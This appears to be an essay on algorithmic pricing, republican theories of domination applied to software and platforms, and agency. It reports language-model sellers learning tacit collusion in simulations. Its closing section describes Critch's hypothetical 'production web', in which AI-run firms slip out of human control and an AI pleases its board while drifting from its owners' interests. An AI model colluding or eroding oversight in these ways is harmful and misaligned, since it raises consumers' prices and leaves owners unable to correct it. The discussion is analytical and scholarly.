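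Competition can make personalised prices benefit buyers. Jacques Thisse and Xavier Vives showed in 1988 that when two rivals can each quote personal prices, both may charge less, because each can offer the other's customers a discount without giving one to its own. Prices that vary over time can also help buyers. Riders as a group gained from Uber's surge pricing, and Kevin Williams found in 2022 that airline fares that respond to demand left passengers better off overall than more restrictive pricing. Such fares keep some seats available for people who book late and need them badly.

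Hayek's argument about knowledge is weaker for personal prices. The can maker who sees tin become more expensive learns that tin is scarcer. But a shopper whose own price rises learns almost nothing about the market, because she can't tell whether the goods have become scarce or a program has worked out that she is in a hurry.

Buyers may soon have programs too. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that shopping software could check far more prices than people would, bringing markets closer to the textbook model. The software will sometimes misjudge what its user wants, but prices will still reflect what people want if the market is large and the errors are independent and average out to zero. However, if a million shoppers use one model that favours a particular marketplace, prices there can rise even though nobody wants the goods more than before.

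### How pricing programs learn not to undercut each other

Smith's bakers had to meet to fix a price. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether programs can fix prices without any contact. They simulated two sellers of similar products that cost 1 to supply. Each seller had its own learning program, which set one of 15 prices every period with only the previous period's two prices in memory. At the competitive price, about 1.47, neither seller could gain by changing its price alone. A monopolist who owned both would charge about 1.93.

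The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimated value for each price in each situation. With 225 possible pairs of past prices and 15 choices, the table has 3,375 entries. After each period, the program updates one of them:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit now + δ × best value available next period).

Here α is the learning rate and δ, set at 0.95, is the weight on the future. The programs choose prices at random at first, then increasingly pick the price with the highest value.

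Across the settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, the sellers' profits ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. To find out why neither seller undercut the other, they forced one program to cut its price for a single period and watched what followed. In a typical case the steps are these, with profits worked out from the study's demand formula for every 100 potential customers:

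1. Both sellers charge 1.78 and earn about 32 each.
2. The first cuts its price to 1.58. It earns about 35, and its rival's profit falls to about 21.
3. The rival cuts its own price by 13%, to about 1.54. The first program, free to choose again, prices at about 1.55, and they earn about 25 each.
4. Both raise their prices by degrees and are usually back at the old level within five to seven periods.

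The price cut earns the seller an extra 3 once, then costs it 7 in the next period and smaller amounts until prices recover. The cut lowers the seller's total future profit by 3% to 4%, with later profits counted for less. Price cuts were unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

The programs learned to retaliate without being programmed to. The value the table gives a price cut includes the profits that follow it, so once the rival tends to answer with a low price, that value falls below the value of holding steady. Retaliating is also profitable for the rival, which would earn about 20 instead of 25 in step 3 if it kept charging 1.78. The return to high prices matters too, because the programs experiment with random prices. Without it, one random cut would start a price war that lasted until another random experiment ended it.

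Economists call this tacit collusion, meaning that sellers keep prices high through reward and punishment without an agreement. In support of this reading, prices stayed close to competitive levels when the programs had no memory, and so could not punish, and when they gave little weight to the future. Adding sellers weakened collusion but did not end it. The profit gain was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

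### The problem of long training

At one standard setting, the programs needed 850,000 periods on average to settle down. If a period lasts an hour, that is 97 years, and no market stays unchanged that long. Calvano and colleagues reply that prices start to rise much earlier, and that firms can train programs in simulation before using them. But when the researchers paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, because each original pair had learned its own way of coordinating. The profit gain then recovered in less than a tenth of the time the original training took.

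Newer methods learn faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used programs that update their estimates for many similar prices at once, and found collusion within 50,000 periods, or about six years of hourly prices. The effect was weaker, with an average profit gain of about 30%, and only 36% of the price cuts tested were unprofitable. The other cuts typically gained the seller only a few hundredths of a percent, so there was little incentive to make them.

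Other methods mostly don't collude. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, ran seven standard learning methods against one another in a market for identical goods, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. After ten million periods, 20 of the 21 markets that excluded a method called UCB had competitive prices. Two sellers that both used UCB kept prices close to the maximum allowed. Whether prices are competitive therefore depends heavily on the program's design, which firms rarely disclose.

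Programs can also overcharge by mistake. Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each one's sales are 20 − 2 × own price + rival's price. The competitive price is £6.67. If each seller's program leaves out the rival's price, and the two prices happen to move together, each program will estimate its seller's sales as 20 − own price and charge £10, which is what a monopolist would charge. Neither program punishes the other for cutting its price, and either seller alone could earn 12.5% more by charging £7.50, but its program's estimate implies that £10 is best. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies pricing from wrongly specified estimates of demand, and includes a test in a model fitted to American apartment rents. Buyers pay too much whether the cause is a mistake or collusion, but the remedies differ, because better software would correct the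 mistake but might make collusion worse.

### Language models as sellers

Language models avoid most of the training problem because they have already learned about markets from text. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) placed two copies of GPT-4 in a market much like the one Calvano and colleagues used. The instructions asked for long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. Within 300 periods, prices were well above the competitive level. Profits nearly reached the monopoly level when the instructions repeated the importance of profit. Another version, which mentioned that lower prices sell more, led to lower prices, but they were still above the competitive level. The result held in later tests with GPT-5.2.

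The models wrote notes to themselves between periods, and some mentioned avoiding a price war. To check whether these notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The model then set higher prices, so concerns about retaliation in the notes were part of what raised them.

Real sellers differ from one another more than two copies of the same model do. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied one feature of the sellers at a time, mostly using the open model DeepSeek-R1. A "patient" seller is one instructed to seek profit over the long term.

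| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with full data on rivals' prices, one with less | 7% |
| Two patient sellers, one using a smaller model | 21% |
| One patient language model, one adaptive Q-learning program | 8% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

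The rise to 36% with three sellers goes against the usual expectation, but with five the collusion disappeared. Ordinary markets with several different sellers might therefore seem safe from collusion.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that the defence covers prices set by software. In markets where four sellers all used the same cheap model, sellers using Claude captured 79% of the available monopoly gain, those using Gemini 72% and those using DeepSeek 24%. Sellers using GPT captured none, because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying. Mixing the models did not reliably lower prices. Mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets using the same models, because sellers using Gemini opened with the highest price and the others priced just below it. The sellers using Gemini then earned less than those using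 Claude or DeepSeek. A regulator who penalised whichever seller raised the price first would therefore miss the sellers that profited most.

How a firm sets up the model also matters. Bichler and colleagues found that models kept prices high, even with identical goods, when they were given the full history of rivals' prices and chose a new price every period. Models that updated only every 25 periods, using a summary of past results, moved towards competitive prices. A model doesn't have to be large to collude. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports tacit collusion by a small open model with seven billion parameters, even when its starting assumption was that prices should be competitive.

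All these simulations use equations instead of real customers, and most keep the same sellers throughout. When Calvano and colleagues let one seller enter and leave the market at random, the average profit gain fell to less than 60%, still far above the competitive level. Airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have begun to use generative AI in pricing, but Keppo and colleagues note that these uses are too recent to have produced much public data.

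### German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where petrol stations must report their prices and pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, could not see which stations had bought the software, so they looked for stations whose behaviour changed abruptly in several ways within a few weeks, such as changing prices more often each day and responding faster to rivals. About 20% of stations changed in this way, mostly in mid-2017.

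Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins, the gap between price and cost. Assad and colleagues therefore used each brand's overall adoption rate to predict whether a given station would adopt. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023), a summary by team members Robert Clark and Daniel Ershov, reports that adoption raised margins by about 15%.

Margins did not rise at stations without local competitors, although better demand forecasts should have helped them too. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted the pricing software, and then by almost 40%. After they had all adopted it, stations were quicker to match a rival's price cuts but not its price rises, which resembles the punishments in the simulations.

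A 40% rise in the margin raises the price by a much smaller percentage. If a station keeps 10 cents of a litre that sells for €1.50, a 40% higher margin adds 4 cents to the price, or under 3%. The study also can't establish whether the programs learned to collude or neighbouring stations bought the same software from one supplier. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities survey which programs stations use, because the two cases call for different rules.

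### The law on shared pricing software

Competition law in most countries forbids agreements between competitors, and high prices alone don't prove an agreement. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that tacit collusion is therefore legal under current theory. If two shops used programs that tracked public prices and learned to punish each other's price cuts, the shops would probably not be breaking the law, although customers would pay as much as if the owners had met and agreed on prices.

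The law can apply to competitors who feed private data into the same program. In 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The software used confidential data from competing landlords, so they did not need to learn about one another by trial and error. The department and RealPage announced a settlement in November 2025, under which the company pays no damages and admits no wrongdoing (Fortune, 2025). The court approved the settlement in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026).

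Under its settlement with the Justice Department, RealPage's software may no longer use competitors' private data when it sets a rent, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*. RealPage may train the software on such data only once they are at least 12 months old, and it must remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts. A court-appointed monitor will check compliance, ProPublica reported. The court also approved settlements with two large landlords, Greystar in March (Fowler, 2026, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*) and LivCor by July.

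A settlement binds only those who sign it, and American courts have applied antitrust law narrowly to pricing software. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled for Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software but had not shared confidential information through it. The court held that the licences did not in themselves restrain trade. States have started to write their own rules. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers shared pricing programs that form part of an illegal agreement, and forbids coercing others into adopting the prices such a program recommends. New York has banned software that coordinates rents among landlords.

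None of these rules clearly covers independent programs that collude by watching public prices. Calvano and colleagues point out that authorities could copy a program and test how it responds to a price cut, which they could never do with a human manager. Such tests would be harder with language models. A change in the wording or data a model sees can alter its prices, so an authority would have to test the whole set-up as the firm uses it. The Justice Department has at least warned firms against pleading ignorance. One of its officials, Daniel Glad, said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance" (quoted by Fish and colleagues).

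### The law on personalised prices

The main rules on personalised prices so far require disclosure. Since May 2022, EU law has required online sellers to tell consumers when an automated system has personalised a price. New York has required a similar notice since November 2025, after a federal judge rejected retailers' free speech challenge. A customer who reads the notice learns that a program used her data, but neither law requires the seller to disclose what anyone else would pay, so she still can't tell whether her price is high or low.

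In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Hayek wrote that where a monopolist might gain the power to coerce people, the best protection was probably to make it charge all customers the same price. In the shop with three customers, this rule would restore the single price of £20. The customer willing to pay £30 would pay £10 less, and the one who could pay only £10 would go without.

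## Can a system without a will dominate anyone?

Hayek aimed his equal-price rule at the monopolist, who might use a strong position to make other people do as he wishes. Republican political philosophers, named for the Roman republic and not the American party, base their account of freedom on the same fear of living at someone's mercy. Most of them hold that only people and organisations can have such power over others, so it is unclear how their account applies to a market or a program that shapes people's lives without wanting anything from them.

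### Freedom as having no master

A Roman slave with an easy-going master might do as he liked for years, but the Romans still counted him as unfree because he did so only with his master's permission. The philosopher Philip Pettit revived this idea and called it freedom as non-domination, which means not being subject to a power that someone else can use against you at will. Isaiah Berlin popularised the rival view that people are free as long as nobody actually interferes with them.

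In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that someone interferes with a choice by removing an option, replacing it with another, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. In his example of domination without interference, an employer could fire an employee for speaking out about politics but lets her say what she likes at election time. The employer dominates her because she speaks only with permission. Power that people control does not dominate them. A tax takes their money, but it does not put them at anyone's mercy if they can vote it down and challenge it in court.

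Pettit and his fellow republican Frank Lovett add the premise that only agents can dominate, though an agent may be an organised group, such as a company or a state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) quotes Lovett's line that "to be dominated is to have a master". The premise has some appeal, because a drought can ruin a farmer without wronging him.

It also comes with two conditions. First, a dominator must have a choice. *Up Close and Personal*, a paper that defends the premise, describes a kidnapper who forces someone at gunpoint to guard a prisoner. The prisoner is at the kidnapper's mercy, not the guard's. Second, according to Pettit, dominators must know of their power, since people cannot use at will a power they don't know they have.

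Lovett imagines an island whose slave owners repent and sail away for good. The people they leave behind may be hungry and ill, but in his view nobody dominates them any longer.

### Masters in general and none in particular

Alex Gourevitch, who has studied the nineteenth-century American labour movement, thinks this view misses much of what workers objected to. Like Marx, they complained of having to work for some employer, even if they could leave any particular one. Gourevitch calls this structural domination and attributes it to many masters. A Roman slave was subject to his owner and to all the citizens who upheld slavery and caught runaways. Workers are similarly subject to every owner who helps to keep productive property in few hands, even if that owner has no particular worker in mind.

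Gourevitch's claim depends on workers having no reasonable alternative to wage work, but he doesn't define "reasonable". Bryan (2022), in *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market*, uses a test from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, under which an alternative is unacceptable if it is both worse than the present option and particularly bad. Suppose a courier earns £400 a week. A shop job at £380 is worse but acceptable. Living on £95 of benefits is unacceptable because it won't cover her rent. If every acceptable option is a job, she is forced to work for somebody, even in a town with fifty employers.

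Pettit, Lovett and Robert Taylor see those fifty employers as the solution. In a competitive market no employer can impose its will, because the workers would leave. Taylor would also give everyone some capital so they could start their own firms. Bryan replies that people with good alternatives can still need someone's permission to produce anything. If ten couriers used their grants to start a firm but could reach customers only through one large app, they would no longer work for wages but would still depend on the app's consent.

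William Clare Roberts reads Marx as describing domination by the market itself. A slave can't act on his own judgement of what is best because he depends on his master's will. A producer in a competitive market can't either, because if she makes what she thinks most worthwhile, she will lose out to those who make what pays best. She also can't contest the arrangement from inside, because offering something better or cheaper is still competing in the same market.

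In *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (2020), Dorothea Gädeke asks whom a man robbing someone at gunpoint in a park dominates. If he dominates everyone he could shoot, that includes a sunbather who never notices him. If he dominates only the person he is pointing the gun at, domination is no different from interference. Gädeke concludes that he may dominate nobody, because he has only seized an opportunity. Domination requires a power that laws or social norms regularly give some people over others, as marriage law once gave husbands power over their wives. She calls this interpersonal domination when a particular person holds the power. Systemic domination is the wider loss of standing, which affects even a woman who never marries, because the same norms determine whose word counts. Rafeeq Hasan goes further and holds that individuals as such never dominate.

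Nicholas Vrousalis takes a middle position, in which domination still involves a dominator but also involves others whose roles hold the relationship in place. The courier's boss dominates her, while the landlord who wants the rent and the court that would evict her make it hard for her to refuse the boss, even if neither knows that the boss exists.

### Systems as sources of someone's power

The usual answer to these challenges is what Hasan calls the facilitation view. Laws, markets and norms make domination possible by giving some people power over others, but it is those people who dominate. *Up Close and Personal* defends this view against Gourevitch. It argues that needing some employer is bad because it drives people into the power of a particular one. Anyone who objects to bosses' power therefore has a reason to change the property laws behind it, without having to call every property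 owner a master. If upholding those laws made someone a master, a think-tank employee who writes in praise of free markets would be one, and so would even workers who support the laws that oblige them to find a job.

This answer works well where the structure puts people under a boss, but it is weaker where there is no boss. Suppose self-employed couriers find their own customers and undercut one another until a ten-hour day barely pays the rent. They have no employer, and no customer can set the price. On the facilitation view, nobody dominates them, so the market isn't facilitating domination. A defender of the view can say that the couriers' position is bad in some other way, as Lovett does about the islanders. Roberts would answer that the couriers have as little say over their working day as they would under a boss.

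Hasan also objects that if law and custom are only tools, as the facilitation view holds, a slave owner differs from a highway robber only in the tools he uses. But an escaped slave who robs an elderly slave owner has power over him only briefly, and everyone around them will still treat the robber as property. Gädeke and Hasan can explain this easily, while defenders of the facilitation view have to add up all the people who might catch the robber.

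### When everyone is dominated

Looser definitions of domination could apply everywhere, a problem that philosophers call cheap domination. If domination is an unavoidable part of social life, the term can't be used to distinguish unjust relationships from others.

The problem also arises for theories about groups of people. Keith Dowding pointed out in 2011 that some group could always combine to stop any given person from doing any given thing. The students in a lecture hall could throw the professor out, so by a loose definition they dominate him. Lovett avoids this by counting only groups whose members can already rely on one another. The students can't, since a student who tried to remove the professor would probably act alone. But if a homeless man walks into an expensive restaurant to use the toilet, any diner who objects can expect the other diners and the staff to help remove him.

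The concept of domination by market forces is harder to limit. Neither a landlord with ten flats nor a tenant who spends half her wages on rent can control local rents. If being subject to a force one can't control is enough for domination, the market dominates both. Gädeke's definition avoids this result because it requires norms that systematically empower one side and disempower the other. Roberts could reply that domination can be widespread without being unavoidable. Serfdom was once normal across much of Europe, and people abolished it. He would still need to explain why the landlord has less to complain about than the tenant, and the obvious explanation is that the tenant needs a home and the landlord owns ten. That explanation reintroduces unequal dependence and brings his view close to Gädeke's or Vrousalis's.

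### A manager, a program and an owner

The first test case is a manager whom competition leaves no choice, such as one at a delivery firm that had to cut couriers' pay from £4 to £3.50 an order because a rival had lowered its prices. Michael Thompson argues that such a manager doesn't dominate anyone, since market competition determines the decision. *Up Close and Personal* replies that even a manager with no choice about pay can choose whether to harass workers or pressure them about politics. It adds that the prospect of lower profit doesn't force an owner to cut pay, because an owner who accepts lower profit will usually still live decently.

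The first reply is right, but the second doesn't fit this firm, whose only alternative to the pay cut was eventual closure. A hired manager who refused to make the cut would lose his job, and his successor would make it. The manager therefore dominates the couriers in what he controls, such as who gets the good shifts, but hardly at all in their pay. On pay, he is like the guard at gunpoint, except that no kidnapper is forcing him. Pettit and Lovett would have to accept that nobody dominates the couriers over their pay. That isn't absurd, since low pay can be unjust for other reasons, but it means that fiercer competition could free workers from domination while making them poorer.

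Suppose a warehouse program cuts next week's shifts from 40 hours to 32 for anyone who picks fewer than 100 items an hour. A woman with a sprained wrist averages 96, so at £13 an hour she loses £104. Nobody at the firm has looked at the rule for years. The economist Yanis Varoufakis describes real warehouses run by "algo-bosses" whose decisions workers typically cannot contest.

Pettit defines an agent broadly, as a system that reliably achieves a goal in varying circumstances by representing them. He includes "plan-taking" agents, which have a ready response for each of a limited set of situations, like a team of lifeguards. A warehouse program might barely qualify as an agent, but it still wouldn't count as a dominator, because a dominator must also know of its power and be able to choose whether to use it, and the program can't choose to refrain.

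The remaining candidate for the dominator is the firm. In *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy*, Muldoon and Raekstad (2022) argue that some people dominate others even when the system runs without human help, because what matters morally is that the bosses chose to install it and keep it running. It is a poor defence that nobody has read the rule lately, since the firm knows it can cut anyone's hours and could switch the program off at any time.

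The defence is stronger in a case that Muldoon and Raekstad take from another philosopher, in which a legislator builds machines to enforce his laws and then dies. They call this algorithmic domination too, but say they take no position on whether only agents can dominate. These positions are hard to reconcile, because if nobody alive can change the machines, either the dead legislator is the dominator or there is no dominator.

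Whether the firm dominates its workers through the rule depends partly on who controls the rule. Suppose the warehouse workers elect a committee that can suspend the program, and the committee knowingly keeps the rule. The woman with the sprained wrist still loses her £104, but under a rule that she and the others control. By Pettit's standard the firm no longer dominates her in this respect, although she may well think the rule is harsh.

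The third test is a fair-minded owner who could change the rule but doesn't, and who gives the eight hours back to anyone who asks and has a good reason. On Pettit's view, she is another indulgent employer, who dominates her workers however kindly she behaves because they get their hours back only by her favour. Niko Kolodny, by contrast, thinks the deeper evil is ranking below another person. As Pettit reads him, a superior who neither uses nor welcomes her power no longer makes anyone her inferior.

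Pettit's view is stronger here, because the woman still has to ask, and the owner may sell the warehouse next year. But Kolodny's view, unlike Pettit's, accounts for the fact that most people would much rather work for this owner than for a bully with the same powers. Gädeke would ask why the owner has this power in the first place. The owner has it because the law lets employers change hours without anyone's agreement.

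### Platforms and public software

Muldoon and Raekstad define algorithmic domination as subjection to a dominating power whose operations an algorithm directly determines, at least in part. They think it increases a power that bosses already had, and describe three ways it does this. Apps withhold information, such as where a passenger is going. Apps also adjust the terms of each job far more often than a human manager could, and reward or punish workers based on customers' ratings, which workers can seldom challenge. Software also usually won't make an exception for someone with a flat tyre, as a human supervisor might.

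Muldoon and Raekstad's account of pay is too broad. When an app lowers the rate for a nine o'clock delivery from £6 to £3, it replaces one of the courier's options with a worse one. Their account follows Pettit's earlier work in counting any such change, however slight, as interference. But a baker who adds 10p to the price of a loaf also makes an option worse, and his customers don't control his prices either. The difference is that the courier depends on the app. Pettit's current theory allows for this, because it limits the serious complaint to choices that matter for living in a society and doesn't require protection against trivial penalties.

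They also argue that promises to treat workers better can't end domination, because a firm that promises to use its power well still has that power. Lyft, for example, can withdraw its guaranteed share for drivers. The alternative they propose is the platform cooperative, such as CoopCycle, a European federation of delivery cooperatives with its own dispatch software. Members can decide together what the program should maximise. They no longer have a boss, but they still face market pressure, as the Italian cooperatives found, so Roberts would say they have escaped only one kind of domination.

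Bernd Hoeksema argues that philosophers need both accounts for digital platforms, and that changing structures should come first. The usual remedies are to let users leave and to ask for their consent. But people click "accept" out of habit, and someone who deletes every account may still have to deal with the same companies through the state. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many European governments built their contact-tracing apps on infrastructure from Google and Apple. Hoeksema's examples all involve large companies, which are clearly agents, so they support his view of the remedies better than they support the idea of domination without a dominator. *A Republican Perspective on Digital Domination* (2025), a dissertation, considers competitive markets, cooperatives and public ownership among the possible responses.

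Maas (2024), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, examines software used in health care, finance, courts and government. People need these services to exercise their basic liberties, so a program that wrongly refuses someone treatment may also take away their chance to work. Explaining the program's decisions wouldn't be enough, because a dictator's subjects would be no freer if he explained exactly when and why he would interfere with them. Citizens need what Maas calls "participation teeth", meaning legal powers to force developers to act on what citizens say.

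Maas gives two accounts of who dominates. The paper's abstract describes domination as a relation between the AI system and the person subject to it, and concludes that all citizens of digital societies are dominated. In Maas's dissertation, *Freedom in the Digital Age*, developers dominate the people who use their systems or are affected by them. The dissertation's account fits Pettit's theory much better, because developers know what they can do and could do otherwise. The abstract's account is also open to the objection that it counts too many people as dominated, since it applies equally to a patient denied treatment by a program and to the director of the hospital that bought the program.

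### Who has to answer, and what has to change

*Up Close and Personal* concludes that who the dominators are matters much less than what gives them their power. Under nineteenth-century British marriage law, every husband dominated his wife, even one who campaigned against the law. A bachelor who defended the law dominated nobody in this way, but he deserved more blame than the husband who campaigned against it. Identifying who dominates therefore doesn't tell us whom to blame, and reforming husbands one at a time would not have changed the law.

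That is sound advice for a legislator, but the woman in the warehouse first needs a person who must tell her why she lost eight hours and can give them back. The agent-based view is more useful here because it identifies the firm as the party that owes her a justification. If she were a courier in a country that had implemented the EU's Platform Work Directive, she could demand an explanation and a review. If the law instead excused firms whenever no person had made the decision, firms would have a reason to keep people out of such decisions.

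Such a review would not help the couriers whose pay fell to £3.50, because the manager could explain the cut truthfully and still be unable to reverse it. Pettit accepts that an injustice may have no offender, as when a new technology makes people's skills worthless. People can then complain to the state, which is able to put things right even if it has done nothing wrong so far. Pettit and his critics therefore agree that structures can cause injustice without a culprit and that the remedy is to change the structure. They still disagree about whether to call such injustice domination, which affects how urgent republicans will think it is, since ending domination is their main political goal.

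The owners may also bear some responsibility. Vrousalis argues that a group can fail in a duty even when none of its members fails in it individually. No single delivery firm is at fault for paying £3.50, because none of the fifty could restore the £4 rate alone. But if all fifty restored it and raised their prices to match, none would lose customers to a rival, though people might order less. Competition law generally forbids the firms to agree on prices, so in practice the higher rate would have to come through a legal minimum or an industry-wide agreement with a union.

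The philosopher Iris Marion Young held that everyone whose ordinary actions help sustain an unjust structure shares a duty to work with others to change it, whether or not they are to blame. That includes customers who choose the cheapest delivery. *Who Should Fight Domination?* (Gädeke, 2021) argues that this model and its main rivals pay too little attention to power, and warns that people who fight domination can end up reproducing it. A firm that redesigned its program for the couriers' benefit without giving them any say might well improve their hours, but it could change the program back whenever it liked.

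## How does this differ from control by an agent designed to pursue goals?

A firm, the program it uses and the market around it can each cut a courier's pay or close a shop, so the damage alone isn't enough to identify the cause. A firm that redesigns its program one year and undoes the redesign the next is pursuing its own goals. The program may only apply a formula, and the market has no goal. This difference matters for preventing the damage, because something that pursues a goal will look for a way around an obstacle.

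### Optimisation with and without an agent

A ball released anywhere on the side of a valley rolls to the bottom, and if someone pushes it halfway back up, it rolls down again. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) calls the ball and the valley together an optimising system. Such a system tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a much smaller set of outcomes, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. Balls on a billiard table don't qualify, since moving one of them changes where they come to rest. A bottle cap doesn't qualify either, because it keeps water in but doesn't bring back a drop that gets out.

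The definition doesn't require a mind, or even a part that does the optimising. A tree keeps growing towards its full size after someone cuts off a branch, and no part of the tree directs the rest. By this standard a competitive market can be an optimising system, although it has no objective function. If one of several bakers adds 20p to the price of a loaf, his customers go to the others and he soon lowers the price again.

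Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom of the valley. A fence would stop a rolling ball, but the robot can lift the ball over it. The robot also makes the system easier to break from inside. Cutting a wire may disable the robot, and reversing one sign in its code could make it carry the ball to the top instead. No change that small to the valley would make the ball roll uphill. Flint calls this ease of redirection retargetability, and treats the difference between the ball and the robot as one of degree.

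*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent more sharply, as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water perfectly, but it isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, since it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become harder to please.

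In their example, a mouse has a square on either side of it. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go three times in four. Going right gets it the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. Suppose an experimenter then starts putting the cheese on the left nine times in ten. A real mouse will go left once it has had time to notice the change, but a clockwork mouse built to turn right will still turn right, even though the two behaved identically until then.

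A similar experiment can identify the mouse's goal. If the experimenter gives out cheese wherever the mouse ends up, a mouse that wants only cheese will stop adjusting for the ice, while one that likes the right-hand square for its own sake will keep adjusting.

Whether a system counts as an agent depends on what one includes in it. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. The thermostat alone is therefore not an agent, but the thermostat together with its designers is, because they would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues likewise treat the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces. Lyft's dispatch program re-estimates the value of places after every match, so it counts as an agent in a narrow sense. If trips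 to the suburbs began to lead to better fares, it would send more drivers there. It would not respond to a planned strike or a new bill until either one affected trips and fares.

### Processes that don't depend on who carries them out

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes a group walking to a restaurant. If one of them stops to look in a window, the others keep going and she catches up. They take turns leading and picking the route. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, robust because it recovers from disturbance and agent-agnostic because the outcome stays much the same regardless of who does which part. Anyone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere.

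When a person or company in a competitive market leaves or refuses to go along, another often takes their place. For example, a delivery manager who refuses to match a rival's pay cut loses his job, and his successor makes the cut. When Uber and Lyft left Austin, other apps replaced them within weeks.

Critch's main example is an imagined future that he calls the "production web":

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that can plan and use language. Competing firms turn it into software that helps managers make more profitable decisions.
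2. Managers find that the software can do nearly all of their work. Firms that don't automate fall behind, so most of them do.
3. The most automated firms in materials, construction and utilities trade more and more with one another, because they can make deals faster. Together they can build almost anything, including better management software, without buying from anyone else. Software and robots replace their last employees, who leave with generous payments.
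4. People get plentiful, cheap goods. Each firm roughly maximises production, but its actual objective lies in a huge set of trained numbers that nobody can interpret. The firms switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators lose the records they need for audits.
5. Boards can no longer tell whether the firms serve people or merely keep them content. Antitrust law offers little help, because it looks for harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well.
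6. People eventually agree that the firms are working against their long-term interests. By then they depend on the firms for basic needs and cannot stop them. The firms gradually use up or ruin farmland, water and air, which people need and machines don't.

Critch then changes who does what. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate as well and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the firms, and stricter countries relax their rules to keep up. Every version ends the same way because faster producers grow and slower ones shrink. Since Critch wrote all the endings, they illustrate the idea but aren't evidence for it.

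Outside markets, too, putting a person in charge of a step changes little if the person has no real discretion. Suppose two countries each threaten total retaliation and rely on software to detect an attack. A false alarm starts a war whether the software launches the missiles or officers launch them under orders to trust the software.

Critch doesn't regard all such processes as harmful, and he advises against treating them as agents. He thinks an account of what each firm did is compatible with an account of the pressure on all of them, much as chemistry is compatible with biology. The remedy under the first account is to give every firm's AI better goals, and under the second it is to reduce the pressure to compete. Critch thinks both remedies are valuable and probably necessary.

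### Would firms that serve their owners end up harming them?

Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI do what its users want, objected in the comments on Critch's post. He argued that if each firm's AI served the shareholders well, it would still automate, join the web and produce as efficiently as it could. But competition explains only why firms produce and invest so much, not what they do with the proceeds. Shareholders need water, so the AI would work as hard to secure water as to build factories, and it would warn the board about where things were heading. If the AI in the story does neither, it has the ordinary fault of not serving its owners, and the remedy is to fix that fault.

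Christiano also doubted that owners who spend some of their money would soon lose out to firms that reinvest everything. Suppose wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income reinvested, and one owner reinvests 95% while the average is 99%. When the economy has grown 10,000-fold, her wealth will have grown about 6,900-fold, and her share of the total will have fallen by about 31%. Christiano roughly estimated the fall at half, which would still leave her far richer than when she started.

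Critch answered that owners would lose control gradually. At first the board meets its automated chief executive regularly and corrects it. The meetings slow the firm down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will suit the board less well, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but none manages to arrange it. Critch added that an AI can serve its owners more or less well, and that small shortfalls can build up. If each decision preserved 99.99% of what the owners cared about, and the losses compounded, about 37% would be left after 10,000 decisions.

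Christiano replied that an AI that keeps the board happy from day to day, while drifting away from what the board really wants, is a clear example of an AI that doesn't serve its owners. Carl Shulman argued that a few governments are powerful enough to force a slowdown. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China account for about two-fifths of world economic output. These governments would have a strong reason to act if their AI advisers honestly told them they were about to die.

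Christiano is more convincing about how the scenario ends. The losses Critch describes compound only if nobody corrects them, and the final step requires an AI that either doesn't detect that its owners are running out of water or gives that no weight. Critch is more convincing about the earlier steps, because each board has a reason to give up oversight even if they all regret it. Shulman partly agreed, since he thought competitive pressure was the main reason anyone would give an unreliable AI so much freedom.

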